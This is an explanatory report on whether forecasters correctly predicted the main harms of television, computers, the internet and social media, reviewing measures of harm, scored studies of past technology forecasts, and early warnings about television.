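# Did forecasters foresee the main harms of television, computers, the internet, smartphones and social media?

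## What counts as a medium's dominant harm, and as a correct forecast of it?

People have long warned about new communication technologies. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces these warnings back to Greek philosophers, who worried about what writing would do to society, and to 18th-century fears of a mania for reading novels. Television, personal computers, the internet, smartphones and social media each prompted new predictions of harm. Some of those predictions look accurate today, some look silly, and many are too vague to judge.

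It is hard to judge whether forecasters foresaw the main harms of these five media. People still disagree about which harm of each medium was the main one, and sometimes about whether a harm happened at all. Also, anyone who starts from a known harm and looks for an old warning about it will nearly always find one, which makes past forecasters look better than they were.

In this report, a medium is a technology through which many people receive or exchange information, together with the business that runs it. The definition includes the business because some harms, such as the misuse of personal data, come from how a company earns money rather than from the technology. A medium's dominant harm is the one that ranks first on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because there are at least four reasonable ones, and they may rank harms differently.

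### Four measures of dominance

One measure of a medium's dominant harm is the size of the causal effect, or how much worse off the medium leaves its users after accounting for other causes. Another is the lives and money lost. A third is public concern, as recorded in polls and press coverage. The last is legal action, meaning what courts, regulators and settlements have made companies pay or change.

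A medium's dominant harm can depend on how harm is measured. Suppose a medium has 100 million users. Nearly all of them lose a little sleep because of it, swindlers use it to empty the bank accounts of 20,000, its violent programmes alarm parents, and its owner sells personal data in breach of a privacy law. Lost sleep may well have the largest measured effect on the average user. Fraud ranks first by money lost, violence by public concern in polls, and the privacy breach by legal liability. A forecaster who had warned of any one of the four could cite a measure by which it was the dominant harm.

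Real cases are just as untidy, even within a single measure. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and settle the claims of 47 states, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October it was told to pay $25 billion to New Mexico alone for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). Privacy is ahead in dollars, but addiction is far ahead in the number of states. The two categories also overlap, because the states in the addiction suit also argued that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

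Legal sums are a poor measure of harm. In New Mexico's separate suit over harm to children, a jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately toward a $375 million penalty, and the judge later added $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). New Mexico therefore won $942 million from Meta for harm to children and about 26 times as much for deception about privacy, but hardly anyone would conclude that the deception hurt New Mexicans 26 times as badly. Penalties depend on how a law counts violations, and settlements depend on what each side fears a jury will decide. Meta disputed the states' allegations, and the August settlement cut the trial short. The totals are also still changing. In the autumn of 2026, another addiction trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection, according to CBS News' *Jury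 selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

Public concern has a different weakness. It can run high and then fade. In the years after the Second World War, when most American homes had long had a radio, Wayne Coy, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, announced the results of a survey of more than 300 pediatricians, psychologists and other experts. Time reported that 90 percent of them thought crime programmes had a bad psychological effect on children. Almost nobody worries about radio drama now. Press coverage may heighten such concern. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a review of British newspaper articles, draws on the theory that mass media amplify public fear by sensationalising an issue, which prompts politicians to respond and deepens the sense of crisis. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a new technology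 reduces the belief that it corrupts the young, which suggests that concern partly reflects how unfamiliar a medium is to the people worrying about it.

Deaths and financial losses are probably closest to what most people mean by harm. But attributing them to a medium requires evidence that they would not have happened anyway.

### How researchers tie a harm to a medium

Researchers understood this difficulty early. *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) noted that children in juvenile court often admitted being influenced by gangster programmes, but that proving they would have stayed out of trouble without those programmes would take much more research. Ethel Shanas had found that delinquent and non-delinquent boys from high-delinquency neighbourhoods liked much the same kinds of programme. If the two groups had the same tastes, those tastes do not explain why only one group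 ended up in court.

The weakest common form of evidence is a correlation, which shows that two things vary together but not why. If children who hear more crime drama sleep worse, the drama may be disturbing their sleep, anxious children who already sleep badly may be staying up to listen, or a disorderly household may be causing both the late listening and the bad sleep.

Changing people's exposure to a medium and measuring what happens gives stronger evidence of its effects. *Sleep Motility as an Index of Motion-Picture Influence*, an experiment from 1932, recorded children's movements in bed over 15 or more ordinary nights. The researchers then took ten groups of 10 to 20 children to a neighbourhood cinema in the early evening, for one to 15 shows, and afterwards recorded a second run of ordinary nights. They compared each child's sleep after the films with the same child's sleep on ordinary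 nights, and the second run helped to show whether sleep had been changing regardless of the films.

In a rougher test of television, Time reported, doctors told the parents of 30 unwell children to stop all viewing for a while. Twelve families enforced the ban, and the symptoms vanished within two to three weeks. Eighteen cut viewing to about two hours a day, and the symptoms took five or six weeks to go. In eleven cases the parents later relaxed the rules and the children fell ill again. This suggests that television contributed to the illness, since the symptoms seemed to vary with the amount of viewing. But the parents chose how strict to be, and those who could enforce a total ban could probably also enforce a bedtime, so better sleep may explain some of the faster recovery.

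A natural experiment compares groups separated by an accident of history. Television, for instance, reached some towns years before others for reasons that had little to do with the children living there. *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, 1961) used this method to compare two Canadian communities, one with television and one without, because no American town without television remained to serve as a control. Two towns can differ in other ways, so the better design measures both before and after one of them gets television and compares the changes. Suppose children's sleep fell by 30 minutes in the town that got television and by 10 minutes in the town still waiting for it. The estimated effect of television is then a loss of 20 minutes, provided sleep would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both towns.

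In a randomised trial, people are randomly assigned to use a medium or give it up. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. Researchers can ask 500 teenagers to leave a social network for a month, but such a trial cannot easily show what would happen if all their friends left too, or if the network had never existed.

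All these designs yield an effect size. A common version divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ. An effect of 0.2, which most researchers call small, means that the average person in the affected group scores worse than about 58 percent of the unaffected group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

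Small effects can do a great deal of damage when nearly everyone is exposed. In a hypothetical population of 20 million adolescents, distress follows a bell curve and 5 percent are above the threshold for diagnosing illness. A medium that raises everyone's distress by 0.1 standard deviations would increase that share to about 6.1 percent, or about 220,000 more ill adolescents. A sceptic can therefore describe the same finding as a small average effect that a campaigner describes as a large number of extra cases.

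### Five tests for a forecast

Once the dominant harm has a stated measure and some causal evidence behind it, a prediction of it faces five questions.

1. Was it early? An early forecast appeared before most households had the medium and before the harm was widely reported. Later than that, the author is describing something and not forecasting it.
2. Was it specific enough to be wrong?
3. Did it give a mechanism, the chain of causes by which the medium would do the harm, and did that chain later operate?
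4. Did it rank the harm first?
5. Did the harm occur?

Requiring forecasts to be specific disqualifies more of them than one might expect. The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to grade an old prediction in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*. In a 1982 report for the US National Science Foundation, the Institute for the Future estimated that 40 percent of American households would have two-way "videotex" by the end of the century. Whether that was right depends on the definition of videotex, even though the figure is exact. If videotex means any combination of communications and computing, the web qualifies. If it means a service in which households exchange messages with a few big content providers, the forecast missed the exchanges among ordinary users that became the most important development of the 1990s. The report also foresaw shopping and working from home,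 but didn't say how much of either. Kelly's overall grade was "KINDA". He observed that in a world this large, almost any behaviour is already happening somewhere, so a forecast that something will happen can hardly fail if it doesn't say how much.

The question about mechanism is meant to identify lucky guesses. Suppose a critic warned that rays from television tubes would damage children's health, and their health did suffer, but from sitting still all afternoon. The critic would have predicted the right outcome, but parents who acted on the warning would have bought shielding, which would not have helped.

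An early forecast is a ranked hit if it named the dominant harm and put it above other harms, and a listed hit if it named the dominant harm only as one item among many. A ranked hit is more useful to anyone who has to act on a warning, because a government given an unranked list of 15 dangers still does not know where to spend its money.

### A worked example: Mary Preston on radio and film

Orben describes a 1941 paper in *The Journal of Pediatrics* by the American pediatrician Mary Preston, "Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime". Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Preston wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less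 well.

The study came too late to count as a forecast. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, and about nine in ten New York households had one in 1936. The worry wasn't new either. In *Chills and thrills*, Dennis reviewed periodicals from the 1930s and 1940s and found that the possible harm of radio thrillers to young listeners was one of the medium's most publicised controversies.

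Preston is more specific, though not throughout. A second study could contradict "more than half", and a doctor can check sleep and appetite. "Severely addicted" is vaguer, since medicine had no agreed standard for addiction to a radio programme, and the general fear for the children's future includes no rate or date. Preston also described a mechanism, in which children formed a habit they could not break, however much they dreaded the after-effects, and their nerves, meals and sleep suffered. But the correlation between heavy listening and poor health doesn't establish that mechanism, because nervous children may have sought out the thrillers.

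Preston ranked the harm first, but only because the study covered nothing except crime and horror dramas. Other critics of the period feared that radio would crowd out reading or create a single mass culture with no dissenting opinions. Measured by lives lost, incitement is a far stronger candidate for radio's worst harm. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, broadcasters at the station RTLM urged listeners on, and a United Nations tribunal later convicted one of the station's founders of incitement.

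Preston's study does not establish that mass addiction to radio drama occurred. Orben notes that the fear has practically disappeared, but this is weak evidence either way, because the children may have recovered or may have moved on to television. On balance, Preston's forecast counts as neither a ranked hit nor a listed hit. The addiction settlement of 2026, 85 years later, would vindicate it only if the study were read as a warning about media in general. That reading changes the medium, the content and the generation of children after the result is known, and almost any old warning could be counted as correct in the same way.

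### Why "someone predicted it" proves little

Remembering the predictions that came true and forgetting the rest is hindsight selection, and a little arithmetic shows how strong it is. Assume that a new medium has ten possible harms, each equally likely to become the dominant one, and that every critic names one of them at random. A single critic then has a 10 percent chance of being right and a 90 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that 20 independent critics are all wrong is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. So the chance that at least one is right is

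1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88,

or 88 percent, though nobody in the group knows anything. With 100 critics it exceeds 99.99 percent, and about ten of them will be able to say that they told everyone so.

If the critics instead had some real insight, and each had a 30 percent chance of naming the dominant harm, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 99.9 percent. Among pure guessers, who are a third as accurate, it is already 88 percent. A historian who finds one correct critic can therefore infer almost nothing about which kind of group it was. Lists make the problem worse, because a critic who names five of the ten harms at random has a 50 percent chance of including the dominant one.

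Critics' forecasts are not independent. Coy's experts agreed with one another nine times in ten, and people who read the same newspapers tend to fear the same things. In the extreme case, where 20 critics all repeat one random guess, the chance that any of them is right falls back to 10 percent. Agreement therefore makes it less likely that at least one critic is right by luck, but 300 experts who agree may also provide little more information than a few. A fair test requires fixing the set of forecasts before looking at the outcomes and counting the misses along with the hits, which is the aim of scored collections of forecasts.

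## How accurate have technology forecasts proved when someone checked?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Since harms are effects, this is discouraging for anyone trying to foresee them.

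Wise found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to forecast accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. People who expected things to stay the same were about as accurate as people who expected change. On this evidence, an engineer's warnings or reassurances about a new machine deserve no more trust than a layperson's.

The historian Jill Lepore found a similar gap between forecasts of machines and forecasts of their consequences when she reread *Toward the Year 2018*, a 1968 book of forecasts, fifty years later. She concluded, in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), that inventors had since produced most of the expected machines, but that most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". Lepore was giving her judgment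 as a reader and did not score the forecasts, but one of her examples closely fits Wise's result. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly expected that people would send pictures and text, and operate computers from a distance, almost as universally as they used the telephone, but he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, came closer to naming a harm in the same book. In a passage quoted in *We'd have come up with the answers* (2019), Pool expected that by 2018 a researcher at a console could match store records of people's purchases with school records of their IQ and social security records of unemployment in their families. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer. Pool described a means of invading privacy on a large scale half a century ahead, but he didn't predict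 that anyone would use it that way, so the passage is neither a ranked hit nor a listed hit.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

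Eight experts independently marked each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the grading for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still happen, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

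Averaging the judges' scores can produce odd results. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thought it had happened. If four judges give a 1 and four give a 3, the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened yet. The judges did disagree a good deal, mostly over loosely worded items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

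The highest-rated forecasts included cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses worldwide, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. The lowest-rated included human hibernation, which appeared twice, and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. Those in computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while no other field did better than about half. Lifestyle, probably the closest of the nine to social effects, was one of the weaker fields.

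Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already following steady trends in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling. Cheaper equipment let more people experiment, which lowered costs further. A forecaster who extended those trends would have predicted most of the devices correctly.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident in their main list, since fewer than half of its items came true. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on it, which might have meant only that most of the items had a decent chance. But Muehlhauser points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from one to five up to five to one, or probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. If they thought everything on the main list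 was more likely than that, they must have given each item a probability above 83 percent.

It is less clear whether 45 percent was a poor result, because there is no baseline. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items. A list of bold predictions that scored 45 percent could be much more useful than a list of safe ones that scored 90 percent but from which readers learned nothing new.

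### How much the score depends on the scorer

Andy Hines, who directs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, checked the same 100 forecasts. He judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. The first figure is near the panel's, but counting the close forecasts as correct would have raised it to 74 percent.

Such leniency probably explains some of the high scores. A 2007 article by Paul Crabtree, described in the Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, rated about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* as at least partly right. Hines reports that he, his colleagues and another futurist scored about 67 percent in assessments made within the profession.

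The widest disagreement is over the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022) reports a widely repeated claim that 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86 percent. Luu checked the list of predictions cited in support of the claim and found that 7 percent were accurate. That gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases, so the two sides must have disagreed about what the predictions meant and what counts as fulfilling one.

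Luu had started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking forecasters whose results were already familiar. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent, the futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, and several others made predictions too vague to grade. To find anyone with a good record, Luu had to choose from memory, and added the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100 percent. Caplan's score came mostly from making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets.

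Luu concluded that the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that expertise in a field made no difference. Wise's finding is safer to rely on, because Luu chose the successful forecasters partly for their success, and many failed forecasters may also have known their subjects deeply. Luu acknowledges that choosing the successful forecasters from memory could bias the comparison.

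Trends help forecasters when someone has measured them and understands what drives them. Albright advised forecasters to look for trends, and Kurzweil relied on them more than almost anyone, but Kurzweil extended exponential growth to areas that didn't have it. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with growth that was roughly linear or slowing. Luu recalls that even in computing, chip engineers at the time expected the fastest growth to end.

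A larger study gives Albright's advice some support. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) and her team extracted 769 forecasts, each looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents by governments, industry bodies and research institutes. They could establish what had happened for 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003. One made in 1967 for 2000 would have had from about 1990 to 2010, so a device that appeared in 2008 would count as a success, although a judge who held the forecaster to the date would call it a miss. Where a forecast gave its own range of dates, the team used that range instead.

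Every method Mullins examined beat uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those ten years ahead, but an earlier study by the same company, which covered only technology, had found long-range forecasts less accurate than shorter ones. The team tried and failed to build a model that would predict which forecasts would succeed.

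Mullins's study was well designed, but its results apply only loosely to harms. Its several hundred forecasts covered technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. The team also excluded causal forecasts, which predict that one thing will bring about another, so a warning that a medium will damage its users would not have counted. They dropped only eight forecasts for being causal or using vague words like "perhaps", so the documents can't have held many causal claims.

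### Why predicting devices is easier than predicting harms

Kahn and Wiener did best in the field that includes television, computers, the internet, smartphones and social media. But predicting when a technology will arrive doesn't require predicting its consequences. They correctly expected cheap worldwide communication, and that forecast would be just as correct if the main result had been fraud, loneliness, propaganda or nothing bad at all.

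A forecast of a dominant harm has to get several things right in a row. The medium must arrive in roughly the expected form, most people must take it up, they must use it in the way the warning assumes, that use must do damage, and no other harm of the medium may turn out to be larger. Suppose a forecaster has an 80 percent chance at each step, given success at the steps before. The chance of getting all five right is

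0.8^5 ≈ 0.33,

or one in three. The 80 percent is an assumption and probably a generous one for the later steps, since Albright's panel measured that sort of accuracy only for the arrival of innovations.

The later steps also lack the trends that made the early ones predictable. In 1967 an engineer could plot the falling cost of a calculation, but nobody could plot how companies would pay for a worldwide network. Companies that rely on advertising have different reasons to collect personal data from those that rely on subscriptions. People also respond to warnings. If a warning about fraud leads banks to add safeguards and the fraud never comes, the forecaster will look wrong even though the warning helped. A prediction that computers will get cheaper rarely has this problem, because hardly anyone tries to prevent it.

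### What people expected of the telephone

Pool later led a study that checked predictions of the telephone's social effects, made between 1876 and the Second World War, against what happened. This kind of study is called a retrospective technology assessment. The work began with the telephone's centenary in 1976 and led to a 1983 book, *Forecasting the Telephone*.

Elon University's *1870s – 1940s: Telephone* lists many predictions about the telephone that Pool recorded. People said that it would strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, move people out of the cities, change how armies fought, take business from the post office, create jobs, reduce loneliness, ruin the art of writing and bring about world peace. They also expected it to help doctors, police and fire crews, as well as criminals.

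Several of the practical forecasts proved correct. Doctors and fire brigades did come to depend on the telephone, and it created jobs, starting with switchboard operators. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company and described how telephone systems would come to work. Wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which would connect any two of them on request.

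John J. Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, was right about a device but wrong about its effects. In 1891 he thought telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, and it was later developed. He also wrote that a world telephone system would require a common language or understanding and would join all peoples in one brotherhood. The telephone has not brought that brotherhood or world peace.

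Another failed forecast was that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool found that it came from journalists and reformers, not from the people who built the telephone system or from experts in law enforcement. The forecast was appealing because a victim with a telephone could call the police at once. A burglar could also call an accomplice, though, and anyone who knew how criminals worked might have expected them to buy telephones too.

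Yet people who knew the communications industry well still misjudged the telephone. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876 and reportedly called the invention an electrical toy. Western Union had more than seven thousand telegraph offices, so Orton had little reason to want a rival to them. William Preece of the British Post Office said in 1878 that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had more than enough messengers and errand boys. Both men judged the telephone by the jobs that telegraphs and errand boys already did.

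Other forecasts are hard to grade because they predicted a use correctly but attached it to the wrong technology. Many people in the 19th century thought of the telephone as a way to broadcast. In Hungary, from 1893, Theodore Puskas ran a telephone newspaper that sent out news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and it eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. Radio later took over the business, but the forecast was right that people would stay at home and listen to distant entertainment.

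Forecasts about privacy are even harder to judge, because the telephone both harmed and protected it. Operators and neighbours on shared party lines listened in, so people had good reason to fear that the telephone would expose their affairs. But it also let them settle private matters without writing them down and spared them unexpected visits. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who wrote a history of the American telephone, saw a general problem here. *Claude Fischer and Raymond Williams* reports his objection that writers pick whichever effect of a technology suits their case. They note that the car speeds up life, for example, when it also lets people take a trip at their own pace. Fischer wanted to abandon the word "impact" altogether. That may go too far, since a technology can have opposite effects and still do more harm than good, but someone has to measure the balance before anyone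 can score a forecast of it.

Historians and social scientists had produced few significant analyses of the telephone's social effects, even after a century, and Pool found this more disturbing than the bad forecasts. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes. His study offers two lessons about method. One is to ask what a forecaster knew about the activity that was supposed to change, such as crime, as well as about the technology. The other is to research the outcome as thoroughly as the forecast.

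Commercial motives complicate the first lesson. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* excerpts a book by Janna Quitney Anderson, who observes that people who predict a new technology's consequences often hope to profit from it. Bell was writing to people with money at stake in the telephone, so he had a strong reason to think carefully about what customers would pay for and little reason to dwell on eavesdropping operators.

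### Four thousand predictions about the internet

Anderson's book draws on a database built by Elon University and the Pew Internet Project. It holds more than 4,000 predictions about the internet, made by about a thousand people from 1990 to 1995. Most households were not yet online, so in that respect the predictions can count as early forecasts.

The researchers first spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures of the period. They then spent eight months searching books, newspapers, periodicals and the web, and recorded any prediction about the internet's future they found, whoever had made it. The material came from nearly 500 publications. This is a much better starting point than a historian's memory of who was right, because the compilers kept predictions from optimists, pessimists and cranks alike. It is not a random sample, because people the press quoted were more likely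 to be included. The compilers also acknowledge that people who wrote predictive books, such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, are slightly over-represented.

Each entry in Elon University's Early '90s Predictions Database gives the predictor, the date, the source and a topic. *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* lists the topics, which include privacy and surveillance, pornography, crime and fraud, social withdrawal and addiction, and information overload. A reader can therefore quickly confirm that someone had raised a given danger by 1995. For instance, William J. Mitchell, then dean of architecture at MIT, forecast online vice based on what the telephone had done for prostitution, and his entry is filed under crime, fraud and terrorism.

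Counting the entries under each heading would not show which danger people feared most. The compilers filed each prediction under only one heading, even when it fitted several. A warning that online shops would track their customers could go under shopping, advertising or privacy, so a count of privacy warnings might miss it. An entry also doesn't show that the person who made the prediction ranked that danger above others or thought it likely to be serious. To learn whether someone who correctly predicted a harm had ranked it above others or only listed it, a researcher would have to gather all of that person's predictions and compare the weight given to each danger.

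The database's compilers also did not label any prediction as accurate or inaccurate, and they thought it too soon to judge most of them. Pew Research Center instead used the project as the starting point for a September 2004 survey that asked many of the same experts what they expected next. Anyone grading the original forecasts now should first check the wording, because many of the quotations reached the database through reporters and editors, and then has to decide what each forecast meant.

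## Did anyone foresee the main harm of television?

Television is a good test of early forecasts because people wrote about it in detail for years before most homes had a set. The United States licensed full commercial broadcasting in July 1941, but the Second World War then held the industry back. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) reports that ownership in the largest counties rose from 20 percent of households in 1950 to 80 percent in 1955. By 1960, national ownership had reached 87 percent. Forecasts from the 1930s are therefore clearly early, but by 1955 anyone warning about television was describing something most families could already watch at home.

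Many of the forecasts from the 1930s were cheerful. In *The Outlook for Television*, Dunlap (1932) printed the views of eight prominent men on the next ten to twenty years. Lee De Forest, a radio inventor, thought that television would make home life more attractive and bring families together. Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, governor general of the Philippines, expected voters who could see their leaders to take more interest in politics and act more intelligently. Bruce Barton, whose advertising agency did millions of dollars of business in radio, expected the public to depend more on newspapers. The bishop of Washington mentioned a fear that people would stop going to church, but rejected it. George Cutten, president of Colgate University, wrote approvingly of a student who would take classes in the morning, watch football in the afternoon and see a play in the evening "without moving out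 of his chair".

### Arnheim's forecast

Rudolf Arnheim, a psychologist of art who had trained in Berlin, was more worried. His essay "A Forecast of Television" came out in February 1935 in the periodical of a film institute in Rome, and an English version appears in his book *Film as Art* (1957).

Arnheim argued that radio is best at carrying speech and music, which are already products of someone's mind when they reach the listener, whereas the eye gathers raw material that the viewer has to make sense of. Radio is therefore poor at conveying events by itself, since a procession without a reporter is only marching feet, scraps of band music and shouting. Television would remove that weakness, and Arnheim welcomed this. Viewers would see a foreign prime minister speak, or the sun on Vesuvius and a second later the lights of Broadway. He thought they would realise that their own town was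 one place among many, and would become more modest.

But Arnheim thought the same strength would do damage. In the past, people could not carry an experience home to show to others, so they had to describe it. Describing something means selecting, comparing and finding general words for particular things, and he believed this work had taught people to think. Anyone who can point at a picture doesn't have to do this work. Then, he wrote, "the mouth grows silent, the writing hand stops, and the mind shrinks."

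Arnheim also predicted that viewers would mistake seeing for understanding. He thought this illusion dangerous because the most important facts about the modern world are not visible. A newsreel can show a crowd in a square, but it cannot show the nature of a government the way a face may show a man's character. Arnheim compared the pictures to symptoms, from which a patient can learn little without a doctor. He proposed that a commentator discuss causes while the screen showed their effects.

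The last step was isolation, because radio and television would let people celebrate, mourn, learn and protest alone. Millions might watch the same ceremony at the same moment, but not together, and they could no longer affect the speaker by cheering or booing. Arnheim ended with a "pathetic hermit" who sits in his room, far from the events that fill his life, and can't applaud without feeling ridiculous.

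The English text is imperfect evidence of what Arnheim thought in 1935, because he revised it for publication in 1957, when television was already in most American homes. He acknowledged that he had qualified some brash claims and tightened loose reasoning. But Arnheim (1936), in *Radio*, had already made the arguments about pointing and about mistaking sight for knowledge in nearly the same words, so neither can be an addition of the 1950s. He was milder about isolation in that book, suggesting that radio kept people apart only when they would have met out of practical need rather than a wish for company, and noting that the telephone had not stopped engaged couples from meeting.

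Professor T. H. Pear disputed the book's central claim, that pictures must favour facts over ideas, in a broadcast talk that a New Zealand newspaper printed in February 1937 as *The Mental Effects of Television*. He thought it depended on who controlled the programmes. He had seen one film that was nearly all facts and another, the documentary *Night Mail*, that was full of ideas. An archbishop had complained that he could only tell his congregation about a distressed area, not take them there, and Pear replied that television might soon bring the area to them. But he agreed with Arnheim about the need for commentators, because the office of a bad newspaper looks much like the office of a good one.

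Pear also had his own worry. People sewed and did odd jobs while the radio was on, and he asked whether they could do so with a screen in the room, or whether it would always "be tugging at our sleeve". This turned out to be a good question, but he didn't answer it, so it was not a forecast.

### Waldrop and Borkin on control

Waldrop and Borkin (1938), in *Television*, were much more interested in who would own the transmitters than in what pictures do to the mind. They named the companies already fighting for control, including American Telephone and Telegraph and the Radio Corporation of America, and hoped that television would not fall to a group "seeking power to destroy democracy". They quoted a report sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in June 1937 by a committee that included several cabinet members. The committee feared a machine that could subtly instil beliefs and disgusts, and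 observed that a street-corner orator with an audience of a dozen could not compete with a broadcaster who reached ten million.

In the introduction to the same book, George Henry Payne, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated a professor's question about what would happen if thirty million homes received the same message of hatred at once, with no time for anyone to reply.

Waldrop and Borkin also expected newspapers to suffer. They thought that a "facsimile recorder" attached to the radio would print the news at home and make presses and delivery trucks unnecessary. Newspapers did lose readers to television, but because of its programmes, so preparing for home printing would not have helped publishers.

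### Damaged eyes and X-rays

Once families had sets, many worried about physical harm. The fear for children's eyesight has little support. In Scientific American's *You'll Go Blind*, an ophthalmologist from the American Academy of Ophthalmology said that watching a screen, even from close up, can tire the eyes but does not injure them. Some short-sighted children sit near the set, but probably because they are already short-sighted.

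The fear of radiation had a sounder basis. A picture tube fires electrons through a vacuum at high voltage, and they can produce X-rays when they strike an obstacle. *When Televisions Were Radioactive* (Murray, 2018) traces public concern about leaks from black-and-white tubes back to the 1940s. Colour sets needed higher voltages. In January 1967 General Electric told a federal radiation centre about a possible problem with some of its colour sets, and in May it recalled 90,000 of them (Tran, 2006, *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968*).

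A congressman told the House that the Public Health Service thought radiation from the faulty sets might reach 600 times the safe level. Scientific American puts the figure as high as 100,000 times. The lower figure is safer to use because Tran took it from the congressional record of the time. Few viewers sat in the beam, which in most of the faulty sets pointed downward in a thin crescent. A set was fairly safe on the floor but more dangerous on a high shelf. Officials advised people to stay at least six feet from the screen and to avoid spending long periods beside or behind the set.

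Congress responded in October 1968 with a law that let the federal government set radiation limits for electronic products. The limit for televisions, 0.5 milliroentgens an hour, followed in December 1969. The Surgeon General had told Congress that genetic damage was very unlikely but that he still wanted the faulty sets back. At the time, General Electric had not recovered about 1,800 of them. In 1969 the executive director of the National Council on Radiation Protection said the doses were too small to have a measurable effect on people.

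FDA's *Television Radiation* reports no evidence that radiation from any television has injured anyone. Some people may still have been hurt, because a few extra cancers, decades later and among millions of viewers, would be nearly impossible to detect. The recall and the new limit may also have prevented some injuries. But nothing suggests that X-rays injured enough people to be a candidate for television's main harm. The people who warned about leaking tubes in the 1940s were right about the physics, but as far as anyone can tell, the casualties they expected did not occur.

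### Violence

People argued for longer about violence on television. Congress held its first hearing on television and children in 1952, and a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held more in 1954 and 1955. History Matters' *The Constant Reiteration of Horror and Violence* reprints parts of the subcommittee's report.

Monitors who watched New York's seven stations for a week in January 1953 counted 3,421 acts and threats of violence, 15 percent more than a year earlier. The rate per hour rose about 7 percent, from 5.8 to 6.2, so roughly half the increase came from stations broadcasting for more hours. Children's hours were twice as violent as the rest of the schedule.

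Critics told the senators that violent programmes might make insecure children more tense, teach techniques of crime, encourage hostile children to imitate what they saw, and dull everyone's sympathy for suffering. The writer Gilbert Seldes argued that parents could not protect a child by switching off the set, because the one child who saw no horror programmes would still live in a world made by the fifty who did.

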